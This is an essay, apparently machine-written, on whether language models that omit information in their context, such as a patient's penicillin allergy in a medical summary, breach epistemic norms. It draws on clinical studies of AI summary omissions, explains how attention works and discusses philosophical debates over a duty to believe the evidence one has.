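# Whether language models breach epistemic norms when they fail to use information in their context

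## Context windows, evidence and epistemic norms

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by continuing the text it receives. An epistemic norm is a standard for forming, keeping or revising beliefs well, such as "don't believe a rumour without evidence". Epistemic norms become relevant to language models when a model receives information that has no effect on its answer. Engineers treat this as a reliability problem. Philosophers discuss a similar problem in people, who can have excellent evidence and still not form the belief it supports. Some philosophers hold that such a person breaches an epistemic norm even if none of their beliefs are false.

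Suppose a hospital's software gives a language model the record of a patient due for surgery, which is several hundred pages long. On one page, a nurse has noted that the patient is allergic to penicillin and once had hives and a swollen throat after a single dose. The surgeon, who will soon have to choose an antibiotic, asks for a one-page summary. The model's summary covers the patient's heart condition, two earlier operations, current medicines and last week's blood tests. Every sentence in it is true, but it leaves out the allergy.

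The summary is plainly a bad tool for the surgeon. It is much less clear whether there was an epistemic error, meaning an error in handling evidence and belief, because nobody lied and the summary contains no false statements.

### Omissions in practice

GPT-4 often leaves out relevant information when it summarises medical records. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026) collected written comments at UC San Diego Health from ten physicians on 147 summaries by a GPT-4-based tool. The physicians flagged missing information 46 times and invented or erroneous information five times. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) found that 47% of GPT-4's summaries of 100 emergency visits omitted something clinically relevant.

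The problem also appears in models newer than GPT-4. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026), in *OmitEHR*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro summarise 25 hospital admissions. Their detector selected the ten most likely omissions in each summary, and two clinicians reviewed them independently. Both clinicians confirmed at least one omission in 24 of the 25 cases. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes by three commercial AI scribes, which draft notes from recorded consultations, and found that errors clustered in allergy and medication information, among other areas. These errors do not make the average summary dangerous. In a hospital trial reported by the trade publication TechTarget, physicians judged about 88% of 100 unedited AI summaries to have no potential for harm.

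What makes a missing fact an omission, though? A summary leaves out nearly everything; that is its job. Lin and colleagues used a model to compare 2.9 million sentences from patient records with the summaries that clinicians themselves had written, and only 5.9% of the sentences appeared there directly. Their definition of an omission therefore has two parts. For a record S and a summary B, the salience of a sentence s is the probability that a clinician would include its content, given the whole record. Its coverage is a grade of 0, 1 or 2 for how far B contains that content. The candidate omissions are then

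O(B) = {the K most salient sentences of S} ∩ {s in S : coverage(s, B) = 0}.

Salience depends on a standard outside the text, namely what clinicians think belongs in a summary, and they don't fully agree about that. At least one reviewer confirmed 141 of the detector's 250 candidates, but both confirmed only 71. The penicillin allergy is an easy case because a surgeon about to prescribe antibiotics needs to know about it, but many other lines in the record would be arguable.

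Checking whether a summary's statements are true does not reveal what it omits. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested models that graded notes against the consultation transcripts they were written from. The researchers paired each flawed note with an unflawed version and measured how often the judge scored the flawed one lower, so guessing would give about 0.5. The rate was 0.79 to 0.94 when the flaw was added or altered content, and 0.50 to 0.63 when it was an omission. Detection of omissions recovered when the researchers split the task into listing the facts in the transcript and then looking for each one in the note.

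### How a model gets its information

Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, describes the bare model as an architecture plus its trained parameters. During training, developers run the program over a huge body of text and adjust the parameters, often many billions of numbers, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). After that the parameters normally stay fixed, and answering a question does not change them. Parametric knowledge is what a model can answer from training alone, with nothing relevant in its context. For example, a model can learn from training that amoxicillin is a kind of penicillin, but it could hardly learn that way that a particular patient had hives after a dose of penicillin.

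Anything a model didn't learn in training has to come from its context, which is all the text it receives for one response, including instructions, the conversation, documents and its own earlier output. *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a tutorial from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, also divides what Claude knows into training and current context. The context window is the maximum size of the context. For Anthropic's larger models it is a million tokens, or about three copies of *Moby-Dick*.

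All this material reaches the model as one long sequence. In Shanahan's example of a simple chatbot, the software adds the user's question to a hidden opening passage written like a script, so that the most likely continuation is an answer. Similarly, the surgeon's sequence might begin with the hospital's standing instructions, continue with the record, and end with the surgeon's question. If the model has queried the laboratory database, the sequence also includes the reply. Text that a search, a program or another system returns to a model is called a tool output. Markers show where each part of the sequence begins, and training can teach a model to treat the parts differently. But documents and conversation don't have separate channels, so if the surgeon types "no known allergies", those tokens join the same sequence as the nurse's note.

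Attention is the operation that lets each position in the stream draw on earlier ones. In each layer of the network, the model computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. To process the token at position i, it compares that token's query qᵢ with the key kⱼ of each token up to and including position i, and converts the scores into weights:

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ·kⱼ / √d) / Σₘ exp(qᵢ·kₘ / √d)

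Here d is the length of the key, and m runs over all positions up to i. The model multiplies the value of each of those tokens by its weight, adds up the results and passes the sum on. Each layer runs many such operations in parallel, and the layers are stacked. The top layer's result for the last position gives a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the process again.

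The formula makes every weight greater than zero, so in this standard design the allergy line enters into the computation of every word of the summary, however faintly. *Context Engineering*, an online primer, points out that any token in the context can influence every later prediction, but a weight of one in a million may make no difference to any word. The weights also sum to one, so the nurse's single sentence shares that total with several hundred pages of other material. This may partly explain why accuracy and recall fall as the number of tokens grows, an effect that *Context windows*, a page of Anthropic's technical documentation, calls context rot.

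A fact can go missing at different points. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could handle only 8,192 tokens, and 27 of the physicians' comments concerned technical limits such as this one, which kept some notes from reaching the model, so it could not have ignored them. Other comments concerned facts in notes that the model had received, such as one patient's work-up for a kidney transplant. A fact can also be lost during a conversation. When a conversation nears the limit, some software has the model summarise it and then replaces the conversation with the summary. Anthropic warns in its tutorial that this step, called compaction, may lose details. If compaction happened after the surgeon's request, the faulty summary might be all that remained, and a later answer of "no allergies noted" would be consistent with the model's context.

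The penicillin case assumes that the nurse's note stays in the window, but even then the model may not use it. In *RxEval*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave models real patient histories and asked them to pick medicines from a list. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose enoxaparin, a form of heparin, for a patient with a documented heparin allergy. In a follow-up on two of Google's Gemini Flash models, the researchers repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, and 117 of 137 allergy errors disappeared. The repeated list added no new information about the patients, so in those cases the models evidently had both the fact and the medical knowledge to act on it, but the first mention was not enough to make them apply that knowledge.

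### Evidence, belief and defeat

Evidence for a claim is whatever makes the claim more reasonable to believe. Wet pavement at dawn, for example, is evidence that it rained overnight. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing evidence is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) explains. A detective would call a bloodied knife evidence, but on one theory a person's evidence is everything they know, and on another it is their current mental states. Which sense we use matters for the surgeon's summary. In the detective's sense, the nurse's note is evidence no matter who handles it. On either of the two theories, it gives the model evidence only if the model has knowledge or mental states.

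*Belief and Credence* (Jackson, 2019) defines belief as taking something to be the case. A commuter who walks to the station for the 8:15 train believes that it is running. Credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who thinks rain is a bit more likely than not might have a credence of 0.6 that it will rain.

Suspending judgment means considering a question and taking neither side, like a juror who has heard the whole case and cannot decide. Friedman's *Suspended Judgment* argues that merely lacking a belief either way is not enough. McGrath, a philosopher at Rutgers University, points out that rocks neither believe nor disbelieve anything, yet nobody would call them neutral. The surgeon's summary doesn't mention penicillin, but that doesn't show that the writer suspended judgment, because a writer who had never considered the matter could equally well have left it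 out as one who had weighed the nurse's note and stayed undecided.

A defeater is a fact that weakens the support some evidence gives to a claim. In the encyclopedia's example, a man tells you his name is Fritz, which is normally an excellent reason to believe it. If you learn he is a pathological liar, you have an undercutting defeater, because his word is now weak evidence. If a trustworthy source tells you his name is Leopold, you have a rebutting defeater, which directly supports the opposite claim. Defeaters can themselves be defeated (perhaps an enemy made up the story about the lying), so what a person should believe depends on their total evidence.

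Penicillin allergy labels have a real defeater, because they are often inaccurate. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026), which presents a dataset drawn from hospital discharge summaries, reports this problem and adds that the labels steer doctors towards broad-spectrum antibiotics and so contribute to resistant infections. AJMC (2026), a managed-care journal's news service, covered a study whose researchers called the high-risk flags in such records unreliable. A later allergist's note recording that the patient had tolerated a test dose would be a much stronger defeater. A writer might drop the allergy because of that note. Simion (2024), who defends a duty to believe, distinguishes such justified rejection from resistance to evidence in *The Epistemology and Psychology of Resistance to Evidence*.

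The surgeon's patient has no such note on file. General doubt about penicillin labels still lowers the credence that the allergy is real, but a surgeon with a credence of only 0.2 would want to know.

### Which norm, and whose

Ichikawa (2022), in *You Ought to Have Known*, distinguishes negative epistemic norms, which forbid forming beliefs in certain circumstances, such as on insufficient evidence, from positive norms, which require forming them. The surgeon's summary breaches no negative norm, since the record supports every statement in it. If the summary involves an epistemic fault, it must breach a positive norm, and philosophers disagree most about positive norms.

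Epistemic norms also differ from moral and practical ones. Ichikawa gives the example of a thief who robs needy people with no risk of getting caught. The theft may serve the thief's interests, but it is still morally wrong. The surgeon's summary has an obvious practical fault, because it doesn't do what the surgeon needed. Whoever put the tool into use without proper checks may also be morally at fault. A case with nothing at stake helps show whether there is an epistemic fault besides these.

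Ichikawa gives an example in which Egerton, sitting in a park, watches a dog go by. He likes dogs, pays attention and remembers it clearly. When his partner asks whether he saw any dogs that day, he sincerely replies that he doesn't know, because it could have been a cleverly disguised pig or a robot. Egerton has told no lie, harmed nobody and formed no false belief. Ichikawa concludes that Egerton should believe he saw a dog, and that his mistake is epistemic. That seems right about Egerton, but he is an imperfect match for the model because he considered the question and declined to answer it, and nothing in the summary shows that the model did the same.

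Others reject positive epistemic norms altogether. Nelson, in *We Have No Positive Epistemic Duties* (2010), argues that there are things we ought not to believe but nothing we ought to believe on purely epistemic grounds. Wrenn, in *Why There are no Epistemic Duties*, regards the supposed duties as really moral ones. McGrath takes the other side in *We have positive epistemic duties* (2025).

The penicillin case combines three questions that can have different answers. One is whether there is a norm of uptake, a positive norm requiring thinkers to take in available, sufficient and undefeated evidence and reflect it in their beliefs. If Nelson is right, there is no such norm. A human clerk who read the record carelessly and wrote the same summary would then not be epistemically at fault, even though the surgeon would have a right to be angry.

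Whether the model failed to take up the allergy is a separate, factual question. Uptake occurs when information enters a thinker's or a model's processing in a way that affects what it believes, says or does. Non-uptake occurs when available information has no such effect. The summary alone cannot settle which occurred, since a doctor who knows about the allergy might still leave it out because the patient already wears a warning wristband. One test is to ask the model which antibiotics the surgeon should avoid. If it answers "penicillins", it was able to use the nurse's note all along, and the problem was in how it chose what to write down. If it recommends amoxicillin, the case looks much more like non-uptake.

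Epistemic norms may not apply to models at all. Norms of belief presumably apply only to believers, and Shanahan doubts that simple chatbots have beliefs in the proper sense. Someone could accept the norm of uptake for people, agree that the nurse's note had no effect on the summary, and still deny that the model breached a norm. On that view, any epistemic fault would lie with a person, perhaps the surgeon who read one page and took it for the whole record.

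## The duty to take up evidence, and breaches that involve no false belief

It is easier to judge whether people are subject to a norm of uptake than whether language models are, because people certainly have beliefs. Simion defends such a norm for people in *Resistance to Evidence and the Duty to Believe* (2023). She complains that philosophers have mostly studied what people must not believe and have paid little attention to what they must believe, and she proposes two principles to fill the gap.

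The Duty to Believe concerns a thinker S and a claim p:

If there is sufficient and undefeated evidence for S supporting p, then S has an epistemic duty to form a belief that p.

Resistance to Evidence as Epistemic Malfunction (the malfunction principle, for short) concerns a process P by which S forms beliefs, such as vision or trust in what others say:

A belief-forming process malfunctions epistemically if it does not produce a belief that p when sufficient evidence for p is easily available for it to take up.

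Simion does not say how much evidence is sufficient, or whether the threshold depends on what is at stake. Her duties are "very light" in that they demand little sophistication and no direct control over the belief. They are also purely epistemic, so a practical duty can override them. The malfunction principle omits the word "undefeated". Read literally, it implies that a juror malfunctions if they hear strong testimony of guilt and an even stronger alibi, and reasonably do not believe the defendant guilty. Simion can't intend this, since she accepts that people sometimes reject evidence with good reason, so "sufficient" must mean sufficient given all the available evidence.

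On her broad account of evidence, a fact e is evidence for p, for a given thinker, if the thinker is in a position to know e and e raises the probability of p on the thinker's total evidence: P(p|e) > P(p). The thinker need not have noticed e, so a table in plain view is evidence for someone who isn't paying attention to it, although a table that somebody has secretly put in the next room is not. The account therefore depends heavily on what puts a thinker in a position to know a fact, which is a separate question.

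Simion compares hearts with lungs to explain why ignoring evidence is a malfunction. A heart in a vat of orange juice can still work properly, even though it pumps juice instead of blood. For lungs, working properly includes taking up the right amount of oxygen, so they can fail by taking up carbon dioxide or by not taking up the oxygen in the room. Simion thinks belief-forming processes are like lungs. They fail if they turn wishes into beliefs, and also if they don't take up easily available evidence.

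The comparison helps explain the malfunction principle but doesn't prove it. A critic could say that belief-forming processes are more like hearts, so a mind works properly as long as it handles well whatever it takes in. Whether a biological function can give rise to a norm is also disputed. Simion's evidence that minds are like lungs comes from seven short cases, three of which are enough to show how the argument works.

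### The table, the butler and the raised hands

Alice is looking straight at a table, yet she doesn't come to believe that any table is there.

Dave is a thorough detective and a close friend of the butler. At the crime scene he finds the butler's gloves covered in blood, the butler's fingerprints on the murder weapon and a letter in which the butler confesses. He can't bring himself to believe that his friend did it.

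A college mathematics professor believes that people of colour are less intelligent than white people. Whenever he asks a question, his attention goes automatically to the white students, and he doesn't notice the Black students who have raised their hands.

Alice and the professor never take in the evidence. Dave takes in all of his but fails to draw the conclusion he should. Simion counts both failures as malfunctions, but not a mere failure to search. In a variation on the story, Dave's lazy colleague Greg finds nothing at the crime scene and concludes that there is no evidence against the butler. Greg is also a bad detective, but his fault lies in how he conducted the inquiry, while Dave's lies in how he responded to the evidence he had. The same distinction separates a nurse's note that never reached a hospital's summarising software from one that did.

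Laid out in steps, Simion's argument looks like this:

1. Each of these people has sufficient and undefeated evidence for some claim, could easily take it up, and does not come to believe the claim.
2. Each of them thereby fails epistemically, whatever else is wrong with their conduct.
3. The causes differ (inattention, friendship, prejudice), and across the seven cases so do the sources of the evidence (perception, testimony, inference), so no particular cause or source explains what the failures have in common.
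4. The best explanation is that a process which ought to take up available evidence and turn it into belief has not done so.
5. A malfunction of that kind is a breach of an epistemic norm.
6. So there is an epistemic duty to believe what sufficient, undefeated and available evidence supports.

Opponents will dispute step 2, since they can say that the professor's fault is moral and Dave's is professional. Simion replies that Alice's failure has no moral aspect, and that Dave's might even be a moral success because he is being loyal to a friend. She also argues that the professor's ignorance must be epistemically blameworthy, because he is morally blameworthy and most theorists of blame agree that people who are blamelessly ignorant of doing wrong are not.

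That last argument is too weak. It shows that the professor is at fault for not knowing that he treats his students wrongly, but his racist belief is enough to explain that fault. It does not show that he commits a separate epistemic fault each time he fails to believe that a hand is up. Alice's case doesn't have this complication, so it is the most important of the three, though it is also the least gripping because people fail to register tables all the time and hardly anyone minds.

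Step 4 depends on the rival explanations being worse, and Simion considers several. Timothy Williamson, an Oxford philosopher, holds that a person's evidence is exactly what they know. Knowledge requires belief, so if Alice has no belief about the table, the table isn't part of her evidence and she hasn't ignored any evidence. Ernest Sosa and Kurt Sylvan hold that a fact gives someone a reason to believe only if they take it up competently. On their view, a man too sexist to listen competently to women has no reason to believe what they tell him. His bias would then excuse the failures it causes, which Simion is right to find hard to accept.

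Simion, in *Epistemic Oughts of Attention*, adds an argument that does not depend on the cases. Suppose Mary says that the train comes at eight and an equally reliable friend says that it comes at seven. The friend's testimony is a partial defeater, meaning that the listener must become less confident of eight o'clock but need not conclude that Mary is wrong. Nobody may simply ignore a defeater, so defeaters create obligations. Yet Mary's testimony still has some weight against the friend's. Simion argues that it would have none if it only permitted the listener to believe her, since permissions have no weight against obligations. Evidence in favour of a claim must therefore create obligations too.

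The weak point is the idea that only an obligation can weigh against an obligation. A serious risk of drowning can release a bystander from the duty to rescue a stranger without obliging the bystander to stay on the shore. Mary's word could likewise make it permissible to keep some confidence in eight o'clock without requiring anyone to believe anything. The case for the duty therefore rests mainly on how convincing the examples are.

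### Breaching the duty and believing nothing false

If Simion is right, people can breach the duty to take up evidence without forming a false belief, though a false belief is an obvious sign that somebody has mishandled evidence.

The thinker may form no belief at all. Alice doesn't believe that the space in front of her is empty, and she hasn't suspended judgment about it either, because she never considers the question. Stewart Cohen, a philosopher who disagrees with Simion about the duty, illustrates the difference between having no attitude and suspending judgment. A reader who doesn't know him has no attitude towards whether he has a sister until he mentions it. Once he raises the question, a sensible reader suspends judgment.

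Others consider the question but suspend judgment. Another of Simion's seven characters, the anxious Neda, hears well-recognised experts say that vaccines are safe, but she suspends judgment until she has done her own research because scientists sometimes get things wrong. In *Naturalised Epistemic Oughts*, Simion criticises epistemologists for having long assumed that "suspending is safe". She thinks suspension needs justification just as much as belief does. Suspension can also lose a justification it once had. In *Permissible Suspension and Evidence Resistance*, a chapter of Simion's 2024 book, a scientist called Gabriel runs two experiments that point in opposite directions, and he reasonably suspends judgment on his hypothesis. Then his colleague Dana tells him of a serious flaw in one of them. Gabriel believes nothing that women tell him about science, so he stays undecided. He still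 has no false belief about the hypothesis, but his evidence no longer supports suspending judgment.

A breach can be even harder to notice when the belief is true. In the first of Simion's cases, Anna, an expert on the geography of Glasgow, tells George that Glasgow Central station is to the right, and George doesn't believe her because he distrusts women. In a variant of the case, George already believes the station is to the right because he misread a map in a way that happened to give the correct answer. Anna's word still has no effect on him, but he satisfies the letter of the Duty to Believe because he already has the belief her word supports. The malfunction principle still applies, since the process by which George learns from other people received excellent evidence and produced no belief. If George later notices that he misread the map, he will give up a true belief that Anna's word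 should have given him good reason to keep.

A thinker can also hold on to a true belief while missing evidence against it. Hilary Kornblith described a young physicist, Jones, who presents a paper hoping for praise and pays so little attention to a senior colleague's devastating objection that he doesn't hear it. The paper's result might still be true. According to Simion, Jones is no longer justified in believing it, or at least not as confidently as before.

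Finally, a credence may fail to move. Suppose a racegoer has a credence of 0.5 that a horse called Red Rum will win. A tipster who is right nine times in ten, whether the horse wins or loses, forecasts a win. The evidence now supports a credence of 0.9, but the racegoer never listens to tips and stays at 0.5. It would be strange to call a credence of 0.5 false. It can be more or less accurate, however, and a common measure of inaccuracy is the square of its distance from the truth, where the truth counts as 1 if the horse wins and 0 if it loses. When the evidence supports a probability q, the expected squared error of a credence c is

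q(1 − c)² + (1 − q)c² = q(1 − q) + (c − q)².

For the racegoer who stays at 0.5, this comes to 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.25. For one who moves to 0.9, it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. The first term on the right-hand side, q(1 − q), is the expected error that nobody with this evidence can avoid. The second term, here 0.4² = 0.16, is the expected error added by ignoring the tip. If Red Rum loses, though, the racegoer who ignored the tip is more accurate, with an error of 0.25 against 0.81.

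Considering credences also reveals breaches that Simion's two principles miss. If the tip had supported a credence of only 0.7, few people would say that the racegoer ought to believe in a win, but staying at 0.5 would still raise the expected error from 0.21 to 0.25. A norm about credence therefore covers weak evidence that a norm about belief does not. Someone who is already fairly confident of a claim can also resist further evidence for it, for instance because of a prejudice against the person who offers it.

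This calculation uses the probability of 0.9 that the racegoer has declined to adopt. Measured by the racegoer's own credence of 0.5, staying put has an expected error of 0.25 and moving to 0.9 has an expected error of 0.41, so ignoring the tip looks better. The problem is resolved by comparing plans before the tip arrives, when the racegoer already thinks the tipster is right nine times in ten. At that point, a plan to move to 0.9 after a forecast of a win and to 0.1 after a forecast of a loss has an expected error of 0.09, while a plan to ignore the tip has an expected error of 0.25. The racegoer who ignores the tip therefore goes wrong by standards they held just before hearing it. *Justifying conditionalization* (Greaves and Wallace, 2006) defends a general rule for updating in this way, by what a thinker can reasonably expect to lead to epistemically good outcomes. The rule, conditionalization,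 is that after learning X a thinker's new credence in any claim should equal their old credence in that claim given X.

### Total evidence and free evidence

In 1950, Rudolf Carnap explicitly required thinkers to use all their evidence. As the philosopher Gerhard Schurz formulates this principle of total evidence, to estimate the probability of a hypothesis H rationally, a thinker should take its probability given E, P(H|E), where E is all the relevant evidence available to them.

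A. J. Ayer showed in 1957 that this principle is hard to defend, obvious as it sounds. Torsell (2024) retells his example in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. Let h be the claim that Eclipse will win the race, e₁ the claim that the champion jockey will ride Eclipse, and e₂ the conjunction of e₁ and many other relevant facts. Ayer's target was the view, held by John Maynard Keynes among others, that probability is a logical relation between statements. On that view, h has some probability p₁ given e₁ and another probability p₂ given e₂, and both statements of probability are true. A gambler who knows all of e₂ would be foolish to bet on the basis of p₁, but it is hard to explain why, since the gambler has said nothing false and made no mistake in calculation.

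This is a purely formal version of the problem with the surgeon's summary. Every sentence in the summary was true, and the record supported each one, just as e₁ supports h to degree p₁, so whatever is wrong must lie in the choice of which evidence to take into account.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good answered Ayer in a three-page note. He proved that someone with the chance to make a free observation before choosing what to do can never expect to do worse by making it, and will usually expect to do better. The idea was not new. Torsell traces it to Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who published a closely related argument in 1931, and to an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Good's theorem needs several assumptions, and Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, set them out:

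- The observation costs nothing in money, time or lost opportunities.
- Making the observation does not affect the events on which the success of the choice depends.
- The person chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, and updates by conditionalization.
- The possible results form a partition, which means that exactly one of them is true and the person learns which.

The person must also know in advance that they will update and choose in this way.

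For the proof, let H₁, H₂ and so on be the possible states of the world, and let uᵢⱼ be the utility of act Aⱼ if Hᵢ is true. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the possible results of the observation. For each act and each result, define

f(j, k) = Σᵢ P(Hᵢ) P(Eₖ | Hᵢ) uᵢⱼ.

This is the part of act Aⱼ's expected utility that comes from the cases in which the result is Eₖ. Someone who chooses without looking has to pick one act for all the results together, and so can expect at most maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k). Someone who looks first can pick the best act for each result separately, and so can expect Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k). A sum of maximums is never smaller than the maximum of the sums, so

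Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k).

The two sides are equal only if a single act would be best whatever the result.

Suppose a bet on Red Rum, the horse in Ahmed and Salow's illustration, wins or loses one dollar. At a credence of 0.5 that Red Rum will win, betting and not betting both have an expected value of zero. If the racegoer listens to the tipster who is right nine times in ten, half the time the tipster predicts a win, and a bet is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.80 dollars on average. The other half of the time the tipster predicts a loss, and the racegoer doesn't bet. Listening is therefore worth 40 cents on average, and the gain comes entirely from being able to act differently on different tips.

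Good's theorem is about gathering new evidence, whereas Carnap's principle is about evidence a person already has. To connect the two, Good treated a person's existing evidence as a kind of record, so that consulting it is itself an observation, which the theorem justifies "provided that the cost is negligible". In the hospital case the evidence is literally a record, and reading its several hundred pages would take a human clerk more than negligible time and effort. Under Good's result, a clerk is therefore not necessarily wrong to skim the record, but is wrong to decline to glance at an allergy note that is open on the desk.

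The theorem has limits even when looking is free. Ahmed and Salow imagine an unmarked clock face with one hand that can point in any of 60 directions, numbered 0 to 59. From a glance, the observer learns only where the hand is to within one place on either side. If it points to 53, the observer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the observer has a credence of about 0.67 that the number is even. A bet that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the number is even then looks attractive, but it is certain to lose because 53 is odd. When the number is even, a glance leads the observer to favor odd instead. Someone who knows all this beforehand should prefer not to look. The theorem fails here because the possible results overlap, so the observer can't tell exactly which evidence they have received. Other philosophers dispute this description of what the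 observer learns from a glance, and an observer with sharper eyesight would be better off looking. But since Good treats consulting one's own record as an observation, the same problem would arise with any record that a person can make out only roughly.

The theorem holds without some of its other assumptions, but not all of them. *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extends it to people who learn something without becoming certain of it. *Can free evidence be bad?* (Bradley and Steele, 2016) shows that it does not extend to people with imprecise credences, such as someone whose confidence in rain is a range from 0.3 to 0.6 rather than a single number.

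A more basic limit is that Good measures the value of evidence by its effect on a person's choices. A philosopher who denies that there are any positive epistemic duties can accept the whole proof and call the result practical advice. Partly for this reason, Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, treats the pragmatic and epistemic value of gathering evidence separately. The accuracy argument of Greaves and Wallace comes closer to an epistemic norm, because they measure success by how good the resulting credences are. Neither argument settles which questions a person must have credences about, and the main objections to the duty start from this point.

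### Too much to believe

In *We Have No Positive Epistemic Duties*, Nelson argues that people never have an epistemic duty to believe something, because any piece of evidence supports endlessly many beliefs. He calls this the infinite justificational fecundity of evidence. In an example from Daniel Whiting, quoted in Buckley's *Against Evidential Minimalism*, evidence that the cakes are burning is also evidence that there are cakes, that the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, and that no dancing monkey is singing the national anthem in the space the cakes occupy. Nobody could believe everything the evidence supports, so presumably nobody has a duty to. If some of these beliefs are still required, something other than the evidence must single them out, since it supports the belief about the monkey as firmly as the belief that the cakes are burning. The belief about burning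 is singled out because somebody wants to eat the cakes or save the kitchen, and those are practical considerations. Nelson therefore accepts only negative epistemic duties, which are duties not to believe certain things.

Cohen also starts from the fact that people's evidence supports far more claims than they can attend to at a time, but reaches a milder conclusion. Since people can't be obliged to do what they can't do, Cohen argues, a person ought to believe what the evidence supports only if they are attending to the matter. On this principle Dave is still at fault, but Alice and the professor are not, at least if failing to notice a table or a raised hand means not attending to it.

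Simion replies that limited attention excuses less than Cohen thinks. People can have a duty to attend to some facts without having to attend to all of them. The duty covers a manageable subset, the facts that a thinker of the relevant kind can take up most easily. Similarly, lungs need to take in only the right amount of oxygen, not all the oxygen available. She also thinks that Cohen exaggerates how much evidence people have. Knowing the basic axioms of arithmetic doesn't give someone evidence for every arithmetical truth, because they can't see most of the connections. And she points out that if inattention were always an excuse, a prejudiced man could improve his epistemic standing by listening to women even less.

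Simion's reply shows that a duty to believe need not be a duty to believe everything, but it is less clear that it gives the duty the right content. Matthew McGrath objected that the prejudiced man might keep busy with mathematics problems and the exact shades of colour in the room, and so take up plenty of available evidence but none from the woman speaking to him. Simion answers that the easiest facts to take up come first, and that a colleague's plain words would normally be among them. If they were harder to take up than the colours, she says, he would have no epistemic duty to attend to them. She accepts the same result for someone absorbed in writing a philosophy paper, who may be rude to ignore a visitor but commits no epistemic fault.

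The duty therefore depends on how easy a fact is to take up, regardless of its importance. A penicillin allergy matters far more to the surgeon than last week's blood tests, but its importance doesn't make it easier to find in a long record. If the blood tests and many other facts are easier to take up, a reader with limited capacity might miss the allergy without breaching Simion's duty. An account that ranked facts by importance would count missing the allergy as a breach, but it would rely on the practical considerations that Nelson says must underlie such a duty.

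In *Imperfect epistemic duties and the justificational fecundity of evidence*, Scott Stapleford (2013) offers Nelson's opponents a compromise based on Kant's idea of an imperfect duty. The usual example is charity: people ought to help others, but they have some freedom in choosing whom to help and when. If the duty to believe is like that, people ought to form beliefs on their evidence even though no particular belief is compulsory. Stapleford agrees with Nelson that, because evidence supports so many beliefs, it is doubtful that anyone ever has a duty to add a particular one. That concession weakens the duty, because a reader who picked up two hundred facts from the record but missed the allergy would still have fulfilled it.

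Nelson accepts that people ought to give up beliefs when the evidence turns against them, and McGrath tries to derive duties to hold particular beliefs from this. McGrath argues that in some cases the right way to give up a belief is to conclude the opposite. For example, someone who believes that a shop is open arrives to find the lights off, the door locked and a "closed" sign. They ought to stop believing that it is open, and the sensible way to do so is to conclude that it is closed. If so, the negative duty to give up a belief brings with it a positive duty to form one. This is a good reply to the claim that there are no positive duties, but it covers only people who start with a mistaken belief, and Alice had no belief about the table.

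### Clutter and criticism

Trivia may not be worth believing even for someone with unlimited time. In *Change in View* (1986), Gilbert Harman made it a principle of reasoning that people should avoid cluttering their minds with trivialities. Buckley uses this idea to argue against what he calls evidential minimalism. On this view, strong evidence for a claim gives a person a reason to believe it, either by itself or once easily met conditions hold, such as having the evidence and considering the question. The duty Simion proposes commits her to a view at least that strong.

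Buckley's main example is Katlyn, who is between jobs, has finished all her errands and is bored at home on a Sunday. She is 32 and good at mental arithmetic, so she could easily work out that she has been alive for more than 200,000 hours. She could also infer from her name that either her name is Katlyn or aliens exist. She does neither, and nobody would think less of her. Because Katlyn has nothing else to do, Simion can't say that a more pressing duty overrides the duty to believe.

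Buckley then adds the minimalist's conditions one at a time. A friend asks Katlyn how many hours she has been alive, and she dismisses the question as silly. This case may not meet the conditions, because she hasn't done the sum, so Buckley turns to the claim about the aliens. Someone asks Katlyn about it and she consciously sees that it follows from her name, but the thought passes and she forms no lasting belief. Buckley still finds nothing to criticise. Resentment would be absurd, her friends have no reason to trust her word less, and her habit of avoiding pointless beliefs may even be an intellectual virtue. Buckley suggests that if no criticism of any kind is appropriate, Katlyn had no epistemic reason to believe the claim.

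The cases of unasked questions are strong. It is hard to believe that Katlyn spends her Sunday breaching a duty to count her hours, and Simion has to restrict the duty to the most available facts to avoid that conclusion. The last version is weaker. If Katlyn understands the question, sees the answer and assents to it, she has done more or less what the duty requires. Losing the thought afterwards looks like ordinary forgetting, and a duty to form a belief is not a duty to keep it permanently. If she saw the proof and refused to accept the conclusion, most people would think her reasoning had gone wrong, however silly the conclusion was. Simion could also deny that every breach of a duty calls for criticism, but a duty has little force if nobody may ever criticise a breach of it.

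Thomas Kelly, whom Buckley also discusses, gives an opposing example. Liz hasn't seen a new film and doesn't want to know how it ends, but a friend blurts out the ending. She now has an excellent reason to believe that the film ends that way, and her wish not to know doesn't weaken it. If epistemic reasons depended on a person's interests, she ought to be able to disregard this reason.

Many of Buckley's allies would accept a duty to take up evidence in the cases people worry about. Asbjørn Steglich-Petersen, for example, holds that evidence gives a person a reason to believe something only if they have some further reason, perhaps a moral or prudential one, to form true beliefs about it. A surgeon choosing an antibiotic has an overwhelming further reason, so Steglich-Petersen and Simion can agree that the surgeon ought to believe what the allergy note supports. But Simion thinks the evidence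 alone creates this duty, while Steglich-Petersen thinks it also depends on the patient's safety. Their verdicts differ only in cases like the ones about tables and haircuts, where intuitions are weakest.

### The sceptic with a perfect record

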